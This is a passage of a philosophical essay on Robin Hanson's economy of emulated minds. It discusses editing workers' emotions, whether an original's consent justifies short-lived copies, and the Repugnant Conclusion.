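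People born unable to feel any pain tend to do much worse. In 2006, James Cox, who also worked on the Inverness case, and his colleagues described six such people from three families in northern Pakistan. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them as small children, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The researchers first learned of the condition through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

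Missing information is only part of the problem. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to give patients whose nerves leprosy had damaged a substitute for pain. They wore pressure sensors on their hands and feet, which set off a light or a buzzer when they were about to hurt themselves, but they ignored the warning when they wanted to finish what they were doing. When Brand tried electric shocks instead, they switched the device off.

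Brand's patients knew about the danger but didn't feel compelled to act. A dip in mood that was still pleasant would therefore have to motivate a worker as well as inform her, and none of these cases shows that it could. The woman in Inverness is better evidence that people can do without much of their ordinary distress. She had raised two children and was fit and active in her sixties. But she is one person, and her memory lapses may be part of the same condition, since blocking the enzyme can impair short-term memory in animals.

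An emulation has no skin to burn, so it could probably do without physical pain and still work about as well. Anxiety would be harder to do without. A lawyer who never worries might send out a contract without rereading it, and an interpreter who forgets words in the middle of a sentence would soon be out of work. In the earlier example, a 3 per cent difference in output was enough to remove cheerful lawyers from the trade.

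### More than a tweak

Hanson assumes that engineers can make only "a limited set of tweaks" to emulations, because they understand the brain too poorly to reorganise it. His scenario has about a thousand useful tweaks by the time wages fall close to the cost of hardware. According to McCluskey's review of the book, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an emulation's IQ. Hanson expects tweaks to weaken inclinations, such as an interest in art or sex, more often than they remove whole capacities. He also thinks the mental features we share with most mammals would last longest. Pleasure and pain are presumably among them, which makes it less likely that workers would soon stop feeling anything. It also suggests that feelings are connected to many other parts of the mind and would be hard to edit without affecting those parts.

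One critic on a mailing list thought this far too cautious. He argued that the brain is highly modular and that engineers could inspect every cell of an emulation, so they could keep what matters and throw away the rest. Hanson answered in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that the evidence didn't show brains to be any more modular than most software, and that the critic's hopes sounded like "wishful thinking".

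A modest lift in mood might still count as a tweak, and two small genetic changes seem to have produced something like that in the woman in Inverness. But attempts to get the same effect from drugs that block the enzyme have gone badly. Habib and colleagues cite a trial in which one drug altered the relevant chemicals but didn't relieve pain from knee arthritis, and another drug that caused an acute neurological disorder. So knowing how a cheerful person's chemistry differs from other people's is not enough to reproduce her cheerfulness.

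McCluskey's remedy would require engineers to make a worker very happy at bare subsistence without changing her skills or impairing her ability to tell good work from bad and care about the difference. That means redesigning human motivation, which is a much bigger change than improving her mood. McCluskey was also writing about designed minds, whereas Hanson's workers are copies of people.

Engineers could at least learn quickly. Alexander points out that they could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any that went wrong from a backup. The restored copy would not remember the failed trial, but the copy that went through it would still have suffered, whether for an hour or a year. Successful edits would spread easily if they made emulations more productive. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em* observed that somebody who slightly improves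 a single emulation, so that it does the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, can take over a whole industry with its copies. An edit that only made the worker happier would give nobody a reason to prefer her copies.

### The price of a happier worker

In the economy described earlier, a million workers each earn 100 and cost 100 to run. If an edit needs extra computing that costs 1 a year, an edited worker costs 101 and still earns 100, so no lender will pay for her. If the edit costs nothing and leaves output unchanged, lenders won't care either way, and a clan could adopt it out of kindness.

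Pearce argues that a brain in a pleasant virtual world uses no more energy than a brain in a hellish one. The same is probably true of emulated moods, since modelling a cheerful brain should take about as many calculations as modelling a gloomy one. The greater risk is that a worker with edited emotions gets less done.

A law could require the edit for everyone. If the edit cost 1 a year, copying would stop when the wage reached 101, with about 980,000 workers instead of a million. If it cost 10, there would be about 826,000. Having fewer workers seems a small loss if the edit turns miserable lives into happy ones. But a data centre that escaped the law could sell the same work at the old price and take all the business, so a government would have to inspect computers as closely as one that tried to keep wages up.

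### Who controls the setting?

In his *Book Review*, Alexander notes that Hanson wrote an entire book about emulated minds without using the word "wireheading". Alexander expects employers to begin with simulated stimulants. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate but can be addictive and bad for the body. An emulation has no body to harm, and an engineer could apply the drug's effect to one part of the brain and switch it off at will. If an emulated lawyer's mind wandered from her contracts to philosophy, she would get a larger dose.

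Control over a worker's reward centre worries Alexander more. He thinks a worker whose boss had that control would be worse off than a slave. Combined with the stimulants, it could produce people who never think, and never want to think, about anything except their task. He sees hardly any difference between a city of such workers and an economy of algorithms trading with one another for no one's benefit.

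Hanson replies that our mental habits exist because they were useful, so employers would do better to repair and reuse them than to discard them. For example, people seem to work better with breaks however motivated they are, and a permanent stimulant wouldn't replace those breaks. He doesn't expect thoughtless workers to be the most productive in the early years, though he offers no assurances about the long run.

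This is a reasonable answer to the fear that workers would become mindless. It does little to answer the fear of control, because an employer could leave a surgeon's intelligence intact and make her feel dreadful whenever she thought of quitting. Hanson also expects slavery to be rare, since a slave owner saves little when free workers earn barely more than their hardware costs. But an employer with a reward switch could profit by getting more work out of each copy, even if it paid the full market wage.

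The worker might want her reward without enjoying it. A surgeon might be desperate to start the next operation and take no pleasure in it, just as the rats ate eagerly under electrical stimulation but showed no extra pleasure.

Alexander thinks questions about leisure would become irrelevant if workers controlled the switch, presumably because they could feel as good at their desks as on holiday. But a worker might turn the setting up and stop working, as Brand's patients turned off their warnings. She would soon be unable to pay for her computer, so the remaining workers would be those who left the setting alone or had no access to it.

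A safer rule would set a minimum mood that neither the worker nor the employer could lower, and let the worker adjust her mood within limits above it. Pearce asks who would administer his paradise and whether someone could hack it. These questions are harder for emulations, because whoever owns the computer can in principle rewrite any mind running on it. How well the minimum protected workers would therefore depend on the law that enforced it.

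### Would the happiness be her own?

Suppose an employer deletes the closest friend of a surgeon whose emotions have been edited, and she feels slightly less wonderful than usual for a day. Many people would think she had lost something important, even though she doesn't think so. Her happiness seems false because it barely responds to what happens to her.

An artificial cause doesn't by itself make happiness false. The cheerfulness of the woman in Inverness is probably due in large part to a missing piece of DNA, and it would be odd to tell her that it isn't really hers. It matters more whether the feelings still fit the person's life. Pearce's gradients would preserve some of this fit, if the low points were low enough to include grief. He also suggests using drugs and genetic engineering to strengthen our sense of authenticity, but this would help much less, because an engineer could give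 that sense to anyone, including a worker whose feelings had nothing to do with her life.

It also matters who chose the feelings. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the worry, which they trace to the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, that there is something wrong with controlling a child's inclinations in detail before it is born. They give two replies for the case of digital minds. First, programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, because there may be no default to leave in place. Second, they might also be able to build a mind with no buried desires that the chosen ones would frustrate.

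Neither reply works well for an emulation. An emulated surgeon does have a default, which is how she was when engineers scanned her. She also has decades of attachments that could conflict with an edited mood. Shulman and Bostrom accept that radical changes to a human psyche could destroy the person's identity. If an edit went that far, somebody happier would replace the surgeon, which might be a better outcome but wouldn't benefit her.

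### Pleasure and the rest of life

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Pearce replies that a shared virtual world is different, because other people there can read the novel you write and you can talk to your friends.

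This is a good defence of living in a virtual world, which emulations would do anyway, but a weaker defence of editing emotions. An engineer could make the friendless lawyer feel as happy as the novelist, but the lawyer would still have nobody to talk to. Her life would be better, but unless pleasure is all that makes a life good, it would still lack something important.

If only pleasure counted, there would be little point in having the lawyer draft contracts, except to pay the rent. An owner with money to spare could save the best minute of the lawyer's life and run it over and over, which might produce more pleasure per dollar than any career. Most people would think this a poor substitute for a life, so they must believe a good life needs something besides pleasure. They can still think pleasure matters a great deal, since a lonely lawyer is much better off if she enjoys her days than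 if she dreads them.

### What successful editing would change

If editing worked and cost almost nothing, a subsistence wage would no longer be a reason to expect a miserable life. Misery would also be harder to blame on scarcity, because an employer who could safely and cheaply make unhappy workers happy, but didn't, would be choosing to leave them unhappy.

The same tools could also make lives far worse. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might create misery outside the range of human experience, and they want safeguards against producing it efficiently, even if those safeguards leave humans somewhat worse off. An employer who could move a worker's mood from 1 to 50 could probably also move it to −50, so the rule about who controls the setting would matter more than almost anything else about the workers' lives.

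Editing emotions would not change the workers' finances. A blissful lawyer would still earn only enough to rent the computer she runs on, and if a specialised program undercut her, she couldn't pay. She may also be less likely to protest, since she feels fine.

Editing emotions also wouldn't settle what we should think about short-lived copies, and it might make deleting them worse. An edited copy would probably not dread its end, which is an improvement. But many philosophers believe death is bad because it deprives someone of a good future. If they are right, a copy deleted after an hour loses more if it would have gone on being very happy than if its life would have been dull.

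## Can the consent of the original justify the copies?

A short-lived copy would usually remember agreeing to its own deletion. A copy of a lawyer, for example, might remember reading the terms the evening before, thinking them fair and signing. Defenders of an emulation economy can therefore appeal to the copy's own memory of consenting. Nobody could make that argument about peasants or factory workers, because nobody remembers agreeing to be born.

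Parents have to guess what a child will be like and whether it will enjoy the life they can offer. The original already knows the copy's temperament, because it is her own, and she may have done the same job for years. In the cities Hanson describes, she can also see how the job turned out for earlier copies of herself. She accepts the terms before the copy exists. As far as memory goes, she will also be in the copy's position herself, since the copy will wake up tomorrow remembering this evening. If the original is willing to face that, an outsider needs a good reason to object on the copy's behalf.

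Hanson made a similar claim about clans in 1994. When one rich emulation turns into many poor ones, wealth per copy falls, but he thought this wouldn't be bad from their own point of view, because their choice would show that they "prefer many poorer copies to a single richer copy", much as parents give up a life of leisure to pay for children.

However, the original may misjudge how good her own life is. The philosopher Jason Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, reviews evidence that people judge their own lives inaccurately. They remember good events more readily than bad ones, and many think they are happier than most other people. They also greatly overestimate how long misfortunes will upset them. Most people recover from most bad events within about three months. Marsh thinks we should take seriously the possibility that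 many people are poorly placed to create others.

An original is surely better placed than a parent. The mistake about misfortunes might make her too cautious, because a long-lived copy would probably get used to being poor sooner than she expects. But a copy that exists for a day doesn't have three months to recover, and an original who remembers getting over every past disappointment may forget how the first few hours felt.

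### One translator and 999 copies

Suppose an emulated translator has a large backlog of work. At nine in the morning she makes 999 copies of herself, and at nine in the evening she ends them and carries on with her life. At Alexander's price of $100 a year, renting a computer for a day costs about 27 cents. If each copy earns 30 cents, she makes a profit of about $30, enough to run her for more than three months.

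The evening before, she could reason that she will still be the original tomorrow and $30 richer, so she has nothing to lose. Or she could reason that a thousand people will remember going to bed as her, and that she should expect equally to be any of them. She would then have one chance in a thousand of getting the money, and 999 in a thousand of spending the day translating and then being deleted. The profit comes to three cents per person. She should agree only if she hardly minds being deleted as long as someone with nearly all her memories survives.

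The second way of reasoning fits the view of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character. Someone could have that continuity with several later people at once. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) takes Parfit's view seriously but warns that we might one day discover a further fact that makes only one successor the same person, even if the others are functionally identical. He compares this to fatherhood, which people who knew nothing of genetics could reasonably have thought meant acting as a child's father and being treated as one. Then people discovered a further fact, genetic parentage, and many of them cared about it. If a similar fact connects the translator only to the original, she was never at risk herself and was consenting for 999 other people when she signed.

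By noon, a worker knows which of the thousand it is. It won't get the $30, and it won't be there tomorrow. It may object to the deal even though its character and values haven't changed since last night.

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, Holden Karnofsky describes someone who orders a temporary copy of himself and wakes up in a hotel room as the copy. He joins a video call and sees another version of himself, who asks him to write half of a report. He protests that he wanted to make a copy, not to be one, and later admits, "I guess I just pictured myself as the permanent one." At first, refusing wouldn't save him, because he would still spend the day in the hotel room and then go to sleep for the last time. A worker in that position might as well do the work, so continuing to work doesn't show that it accepts the terms.

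A defender could compare the worker to someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses. She can't demand her money back just because she had pictured herself winning. This is a good reply if the original seriously considered that she might turn out to be a worker, but it fails if she assumed she would be the one who got the money. Karnofsky expects most people to rehearse the conversation in their heads before agreeing, and suggests that the company making the copies could require a consultation.

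### The forgotten party

How much the workers lose at nine in the evening depends on what it is like to end. Hanson compared it to forgetting a party. Suppose you drink so much at a party that the next morning you remember nothing after six o'clock. Nobody will ever recall what you thought during those hours, but hardly anyone would say that a person died. Now suppose that at six you had stayed at home and sent a copy, which ended at midnight. You would wake up with the same memories as in the first case. Hanson predicted that emulations would come to see the two cases as much alike, and in his book they regard a short-lived copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

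Hanson also wrote that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death. The newsletter Exolymph (2016) replied that the soldier still dies, because starting up an earlier copy doesn't keep him alive. The essay *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* imagines someone who backs up her mind before rafting on lava. If the raft catches fire, she experiences exactly what she would have experienced without a backup. Like life insurance, the backup helps the people she leaves behind.

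The two cases differ physically. The drinker wakes up with the same brain, which has kept working all night, while the copy's computer shuts down or switches to running something else. If survival requires the same brain or computer to keep going, the copy dies and the drinker doesn't. If it requires only that someone carries on with the same character, the same plans and nearly all the same memories, neither dies.

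One of Karnofsky's characters, Alice, takes the second view. She has just become an emulation in a process that destroyed her biological brain, but she says she isn't dead. Death frightens her because there would be nobody like her left, her plans would stay unfinished, and the people who care about her would lose her. None of this happens when an hour-old copy ends. *What counts as death*, an essay on Karnofsky's site, says that puzzles about copying stop confusing its author when he thinks about his projects and relationships. He thinks that at least a few times he has already changed enough to have gone most of the way towards death.

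On this view, it matters how long the copy has lived. After an hour it has almost nothing that the original lacks, but after twenty years it has friends, skills and plans of its own, which would be lost with it. Hanson's comparison is therefore most convincing for tasks that take about an hour, which he expects to be very common. It is much less convincing for the workers in his Overcoming Bias post *Ems Like Alters?*, who are evicted from their hardware by their owners when their training becomes obsolete.

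Forgetting an hour doesn't change how the hour felt. Parfit imagined patients who have to stay awake through a painful operation and then take a drug that makes them forget it. They still suffer during the operation. So even if ending a copy is no worse than forgetting a party, it doesn't make a frightening hour any less bad for the copy that lived through it.

### Who keeps the house?

Hanson's contract lawyer keeps her spouse, job and paintings. Her copy remembers the marriage but can't return to it, and may start out in debt.

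Suppose the original agrees to a $100 loan at 10 per cent annual interest, which the copy has to repay. If the copy has $10 a year left after paying its running costs, all of that goes on interest and it never gets out of debt.

A defender could point out that people bind their later selves all the time. Someone who takes out a mortgage at thirty still has to pay it at fifty, however much she has changed. So a copy can't escape an agreement just by changing its mind. But the fifty-year-old has had the house for twenty years, whereas the copy is held to an obligation whose benefit went to someone else.

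Bradley and Saad make a related point against the view that we could offset harms to an emulation by giving it pleasures. Even if that works within one life, it doesn't work between lives. If someone steals from you, their generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for it. Similarly, the translator's $30 doesn't compensate the copies who earned it, unless she and they are the same person in the sense that matters. Few people would say that a lawyer and a copy that has spent ten years paying off a loan are the same person in that sense.

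Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse to lend to an emulation if any other copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. This would make lending safer, but it would also pressure a copy that thought its terms were unfair to keep paying, since refusing could cut off credit to its whole family.

### When only the willing are copied

Suppose an employer offers a thousand translators the same harsh terms. Ten agree, and the employer makes 100,000 copies of each. All million copies remember consenting, although 99 per cent of the people who got the offer refused it. Alexander worries in his *Book Review* that an emulation economy could ignore the moral horror of nearly everyone by copying the few who don't share it.

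We could still learn something from their consent if the ten had thought hard about the copies' lives. But it would be easier to recruit people who care little about what happens to their copies. In *Superintelligence 18*, a reader argued that some people would agree to copying with "absolutely minimal (quite possibly none at all)" assurances about what happens to the copy. The obvious candidates are selfish people who don't identify with their copies, because they would see the contract as money in return for something that happens to a stranger. The reader thought we could already find many such people.

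The argument from consent has a serious problem, because an original's reason to insist on good terms depends on how she regards her copies. If she expects to be any of the thousand copies, she has a strong reason, so her agreement is good evidence that the terms are bearable. If she cares about the copy as she would about a child, she has some reason. If she thinks of the copy as a stranger, she has none and will sign almost anything that pays. Since the market copies whoever accepts the cheapest terms, it will tend to favour the people whose consent is the weakest evidence, along with those who truly don't mind hardship or deletion.

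The reader added that emulations facing starvation would also agree to experiments on their own minds, perhaps in return for a promise that nobody would leave them in abject pain. Hanson answered that workers near subsistence have little to donate, so nobody would bother to select people for their willingness to give things up. That is a fair point about money, but an employer can still get workers who have no money to accept longer hours, worse conditions or changes to their minds.

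Hanson's claim about clans has the same weakness. In *Ems Like Alters?* he predicts that emulations will adopt whatever attitudes make their clan most productive, and that if this means ending lives casually, such attitudes "will come to dominate". Clans would then approve of many poor copies whether or not those copies had good lives. To show how flexible human morality can be, he points to the treatment of people with multiple personalities. In his view, the extra personalities have their own beliefs and memories, yet the public has long accepted that therapists get rid of them as quickly as possible. Many therapists would reply that they try to merge the personalities, so that one person keeps all the memories. A short-lived copy's memories, by contrast, usually disappear with it.

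Who speaks for the clan also matters. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, but that votes weighted by running speed could be feasible. Under that system, slow retirees would have little influence, and a copy made for an hour's work would almost never exist on polling day. So a clan's preference for many poor copies would mostly reflect what its long-lived members want.

### Creating people on bad terms

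Philosophers had thought about children born under bad terms long before anyone applied the idea to emulations. In a case Kavka published in 1982, a couple conceives a child to sell into slavery for $50,000 because they want to buy a yacht. It is hard to say that the couple made the child worse off, since it would not otherwise exist.

Parfit called this sort of difficulty the non-identity problem. One of his examples is a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different baby, from a different egg and sperm. So her child can't complain that waiting would have made it better off, as long as its life is worth living. Most people still think she had a reason to wait.

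An employer of emulations could offer the same excuse, that this worker would never have existed on better terms. But the excuse is weaker for copies than for babies. A slight change in the time of conception produces a different child, whereas the translator could start the same file on the same computer at the same time whether she lets it run for a day or a year, and whether she gives it a debt or some savings. So the worker can plausibly say that it would have been the same worker on better terms, and the employer has to show that nobody would have paid for it on those terms. That may be true of a copy whose wage barely covers its computer, but the translator could have given each worker three cents.

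The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that even ordinary parents do something morally risky. She imagines a rich man who can't contact the people on a neighbouring island, so he drops gold cubes on them, each worth $5 million. One cube breaks a man's arm, and the man agrees that he is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the donor still wronged him, because we may injure someone without their consent to save them from a worse injury, but not merely to give them a benefit. A person who is never born suffers nothing, so having a child doesn't save it from harm. Parents expose the child to illness, grief and death in order to give it a benefit, and they can't ask for its consent first.

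The consent of the original is more persuasive here than anywhere else. Nobody can ask an unborn child for consent, but an hour before the copy exists, somebody can ask the original, who has exactly the copy's mind. If she would accept both the broken arm and the gold for herself, she comes closer to consenting for the copy than any parent can to consenting for a child. But if she takes the gold and leaves the copy with the broken arm, her agreement justifies no more than that of Kavka's couple.

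In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery should not be enforced. Mill normally treats a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds what they chose at least endurable, but the seller gives up every later choice, and freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". An original who signs a copy into permanent service goes further than Mill's seller, because she gives up someone else's freedom while keeping her own.

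Mill also cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal service should bind people only for a limited time. A law based on this would have to count time as the worker experiences it, because a one-month contract would last 83 years for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed.

These arguments are mostly about whether it is wrong to make the copies, and consent might make that permissible without making the copies' lives good. We generally let adults agree to miserable jobs, but they are still miserable in them. When we judge the outcome, consent matters mainly as evidence about the copies' welfare, so it is important whether the person consenting had any reason to care about that welfare.

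### Files that outlast the agreement

An original can agree only to the uses she knows about. *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry about a researcher, Miguel Acevedo, who lets colleagues scan his brain in 2031. At first people copy the scan only with his permission. Later they stop asking, and American courts rule that he has no right to control it. He calls the scan the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. Long after his death, people still run the scan and put it to work.

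Each copy wakes up believing it is 2031, in a good mood and eager to help. Most later scans wake up in terror and have to be coerced into working, so Acevedo's willingness is part of what makes his file valuable. He later withdrew his consent, but the scan was made before he had any regrets. A copy started tomorrow could sincerely agree to work while knowing nothing of what had happened since the scan.

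Theft would remove even this appearance of consent. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". He thought emulations might prefer physical bodies whose skulls self-destruct if broken into, and might avoid travelling as data without strong encryption. In *The Age of Em* he says there are many ways to prevent mind theft. He also thinks emulations could afford to save themselves every five minutes of their own time. A twelve-hour working day would then produce 144 saved states, and a thief would need to steal only one of them.

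### Terms that would make consent count for more

The most useful protection would be a real option to leave. Karnofsky's reluctant copy eventually gets two better offers. He can write his half of the report and then retire to a slower community, or he can stay at normal speed as a kind of identical twin. If he stays, neither he nor the original may ever make a temporary copy again. A worker who could leave but chose to keep working would give us much better evidence of consent than one who faces deletion either way.

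Such an exit could be expensive for short jobs. On Alexander's figures, $10 of savings pays for a permanent retirement at a thousandth of normal speed. Giving that to each of the 999 translators would cost $9,990, while renting the computers for their day's work costs $274. At a hundred-thousandth of normal speed, the bill would fall to about $100, but each retiree would experience about five minutes a year. Higher interest rates in a fast-growing economy would make retirement cheaper, but employers would still have a strong reason to prefer people who never ask to retire.

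The right to leave would also need limits, or somebody would have to support everyone who used it. Another reader in *Superintelligence 18* proposed letting a limited number of copies leave their families each year, with the number based on economic growth. The rest would wait, either running very slowly or switched off. But the quota would fill up just when many copies were badly treated and wanted to leave.

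Letting consent be revoked would help with the problem in *Lena*. The law could forbid starting a saved mind without recent consent from its original, or from a later copy who knows how the file is being used. A worker could also have the right to end its contract after a fixed period of subjective time. Neither protection would do much against thieves, or in a country whose courts ruled as Acevedo's did.

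A minimum endowment would make the original share the cost of her decision. If the translator had to divide her $10,000 equally among a thousand people, each would get $10, the same amount as Alexander's retirement fund. She would make far fewer copies on those terms. In the economy described earlier, where a million workers each cost 100 a year to run, an endowment that added 25 to each worker's yearly cost would reduce their number to 640,000.

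Copying also allows a test that no parent can run. The translator could make one copy first, explain the terms to it, and have someone independent ask it at noon whether it still agrees. The other 998 would start with the same mind, so its answer would be a good guide to theirs. If it objected, she would have wronged one person instead of 999, and she could make amends by letting it stay.

She could go further and draw lots after the copying to decide which of the thousand keeps her house, savings and future. She could then no longer sign expecting someone else to do the work, so even a selfish person who doesn't identify with her copies would have to read the terms carefully. This would work only among emulations, though, because a biological human who pays for a scan already knows that the emulation will be the one to do the work.

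## Is this the Repugnant Conclusion made real?

Even if every worker in Hanson's cities had a life that was good, but only barely, many people would find the cities appalling, because a few billion people living splendidly seem better than trillions scraping by. One reader of Hanson's work said he accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and sees nothing repugnant about it. But the Repugnant Conclusion is a precise claim, and a crowded, poor world isn't necessarily an example of it.

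Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. It is the claim that, however well a population of ten billion or more lives, we can imagine a much larger one that would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life "barely worth living". Parfit didn't want to believe this, but found it very hard to avoid.

The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion by simple arithmetic. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, their total is one trillion. A population in which everyone has a welfare of 1 exceeds that total once it has more than a trillion members. If everyone has only 0.01, it needs more than 100 trillion. In general, a population with any welfare *w* above zero, however small, has a larger total than *N* people with welfare *H* once it has more than *NH*/*w* members.

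### A partial match

Low pay doesn't make the workers' lives barely worth living. If those lives are well worth living, there is little to find repugnant. If they are bad, each copy makes the world worse even on the total view.

Parfit could also make the larger population as big as his argument needed, but an economy can support only so many workers. In the economy described earlier, copying turns a hundred well-paid workers into a million at subsistence. Suppose each of the hundred had a welfare of 80, for a total of 8,000. If each of the million has a welfare of 1, the total rises to a million. If each has 0.005, their lives are still worth living, but the total falls to 5,000. Parfit could raise it above 8,000 by imagining more than 1.6 million workers, but this economy couldn't support them, because the wage would fall to 79 and each computer costs 100. If each of the million has a welfare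 of −1, the total is minus a million.

Lenders have no reason to check whether copying raises total welfare, so a Malthusian world could be worse than the one Parfit found repugnant. It might have the poor lives without the larger total that was supposed to make up for them. *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen 2001) compares Parfit's problem to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth any sacrifice. In both arguments the payoffs can grow without limit, but an emulation economy has a limit, so we have to estimate its total welfare.

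The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that "other things being equal" also means assuming that considerations such as promises and rights don't decide the comparison. In Hanson's cities, they might decide it. Some people could own other people's files, and courts might enforce contracts that copies regret. About a thousand personalities would fill most of the jobs. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still object to all of these arrangements.

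Finally, nobody in Parfit's larger population is well off, whereas Hanson's world would still have many rich owners. The early emulations, however, would lose their high wages.

### Lives just above zero

Parfit imagined people losing the best things in life one at a time as the population grew. They would lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes", bland background music and plain food, were left. An emulation needn't lose any of this, because a recording or a virtual Venice costs almost nothing to copy. But work would leave it little time to enjoy them.

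Other philosophers imagine much simpler lives. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* mentions oysters and newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. An emulated lawyer would have a human mind, with ambitions and memories of better times, so her life could be mediocre in ways an oyster's can't.

However, some emulations would have lives no longer than an oyster's. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours. If a happy life of that length has a welfare of 100, a copy that is just as happy for one hour has a welfare of about 0.00014. Its life would be barely worth living only because it was so brief. On the total view, 700,000 of these copies are worth as much as one happy person who lives to eighty. A city full of them would contain trillions of barely good lives, but nobody in it would look unhappy.

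A life can also be barely good because great suffering nearly cancels out great joy. The blog post *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant* proposes a version of Parfit's conclusion in which the larger population has lives of this kind. An employer who alternated rewards with threats might produce such lives.

It is hard to say when the joy in such a life outweighs the suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine people who spend part of their time feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest feeling as if they were being tortured. On average, respondents thought these people would have to be happy about 75 per cent of the time for their world to be better than nothing. Respondents may have given suffering extra weight, or thought that torture feels worse than falling in love feels good. Either way, they would probably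 reject a worker's life that was 51 per cent bliss and 49 per cent agony.

Barely good lives may be more familiar than any of these. In *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, Ryberg (2004) argues that even a privileged life is often close to neutral from day to day, since much of it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and the good and bad parts largely offset each other. He thinks we overrate such lives because we remember them selectively, adapt our preferences to what we have, and evolved to protect ourselves. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has also suggested that people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. If they are right, the people in Parfit's larger population would live much as we do, which is far less repugnant.

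A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten offers some support for this. Evolution made people want to survive even in dreadful conditions, so anyone who wants to die has probably been well below neutral for a long time. Someone at 0.01 would then be far from suicidal and might have a fairly decent life.

An experienced emulation in a job it likes would probably have a life much like an ordinary professional's, with longer hours and more pleasant surroundings. On the British figures given earlier, working twelve hours a day instead of eight lowers average happiness by about two points out of 100. This hardly matters if ordinary lives are far above neutral. But if Ryberg is right and they are only slightly above it, by say, one point, the extra hours would be enough to make the emulation's life bad.

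### Huemer's argument

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we should simply accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, compares three worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

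A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more total welfare and share it equally. If both judgments are right, Z must be better than A. The same reasoning works with other numbers whenever Z has more total welfare than A.

Huemer defends each step. Everyone in A+ would be glad, for selfish reasons, that the world is like A+ rather than A. Hardly anyone thinks equality is bad in itself, so it is hard to prefer A+ to Z. And someone who preferred A to Z, Z to A+ and A+ to A would pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started, with less money.

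An emulation economy wouldn't grow in this way, because the first workers lose most of their pay as others arrive. McCluskey similarly argues on the Bayesian Investor Blog that creating new minds doesn't just add good lives to the world if they use up matter that existing minds need. This doesn't refute Huemer, who compares finished worlds regardless of how they came about. But his argument favours the emulation world only if its total welfare is greater.

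Huemer also thinks we are biased towards people who already exist. He imagines Jon and Mary, who have two children and are considering a third. A friend advises against it because they would be slightly worse off, although the child would have a good life. The advice sounds reasonable. They have a daughter, Sally, anyway, and twenty years later the friend says at dinner that it would have been better if she had never been born. This sounds outrageous, although everything has turned out as expected. Similarly, it is easier to oppose making a million copies than to tell a million contented workers that the world would be better without them. But the friend's remark shocks us partly because it is so rude to Sally, and its rudeness doesn't make it false.

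### Can we trust our reaction?

Most people still feel that Z is worse than A. Huemer offers several reasons to distrust that feeling. One is that when we picture the two worlds, we probably ask which we would rather live in, and that ignores how many other people get to live. Tännsjö suggests that a fairer test would compare living in Z for certain with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist. With Huemer's numbers, the choice is between a certain welfare of 3 and a one in a hundred chance of 100.

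We are also bad at imagining large numbers. Huemer illustrates this with a joke about a man who panics because he thinks the sun will burn out in five million years, then calms down when he learns it will take five billion. We also underestimate how small amounts add up. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. We may also be unable to tell a slightly good life from a slightly bad one, so when we try to picture people at a welfare level of 2, we may be picturing people at −1.

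These are good reasons to be less confident that Z is worse, but they don't show that it is better. Some philosophers also think Z is worse because the best things in life are worth more than any quantity of lesser things. If no amount of muzak and potatoes can make up for losing Mozart, then Z has less welfare than A no matter how many people live there. This view would support the case for a Malthusian population of emulations only if they had time for things like Mozart.

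The difficulty is deciding where the unbridgeable gap comes. Huemer points out that Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, who is only slightly better than someone else, and so on "all the way down to Enya". The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that if some number of excellent days beats any number of dull ones, then somewhere in between there must be two almost identical kinds of day where some number of the better kind beats any number of the worse. The two kinds might differ by no more than one pinprick in the thumb.

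Late in his life, Parfit tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that very different populations can be only imprecisely comparable, so one needn't be better just because it is much larger. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that this view also has objectionable implications.

### What people say when asked

Caviola and colleagues tested how people weigh numbers against quality of life. They asked participants to compare a civilisation of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger, less happy one, on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to 100 (the greatest bliss). They told participants that neither civilisation would be short of resources or overcrowded. Participants answered from 1 (the small civilisation was definitely better) to 7 (the large one was definitely better), with 4 meaning the two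 were equally good. Some had to answer quickly, while others had to think hard.

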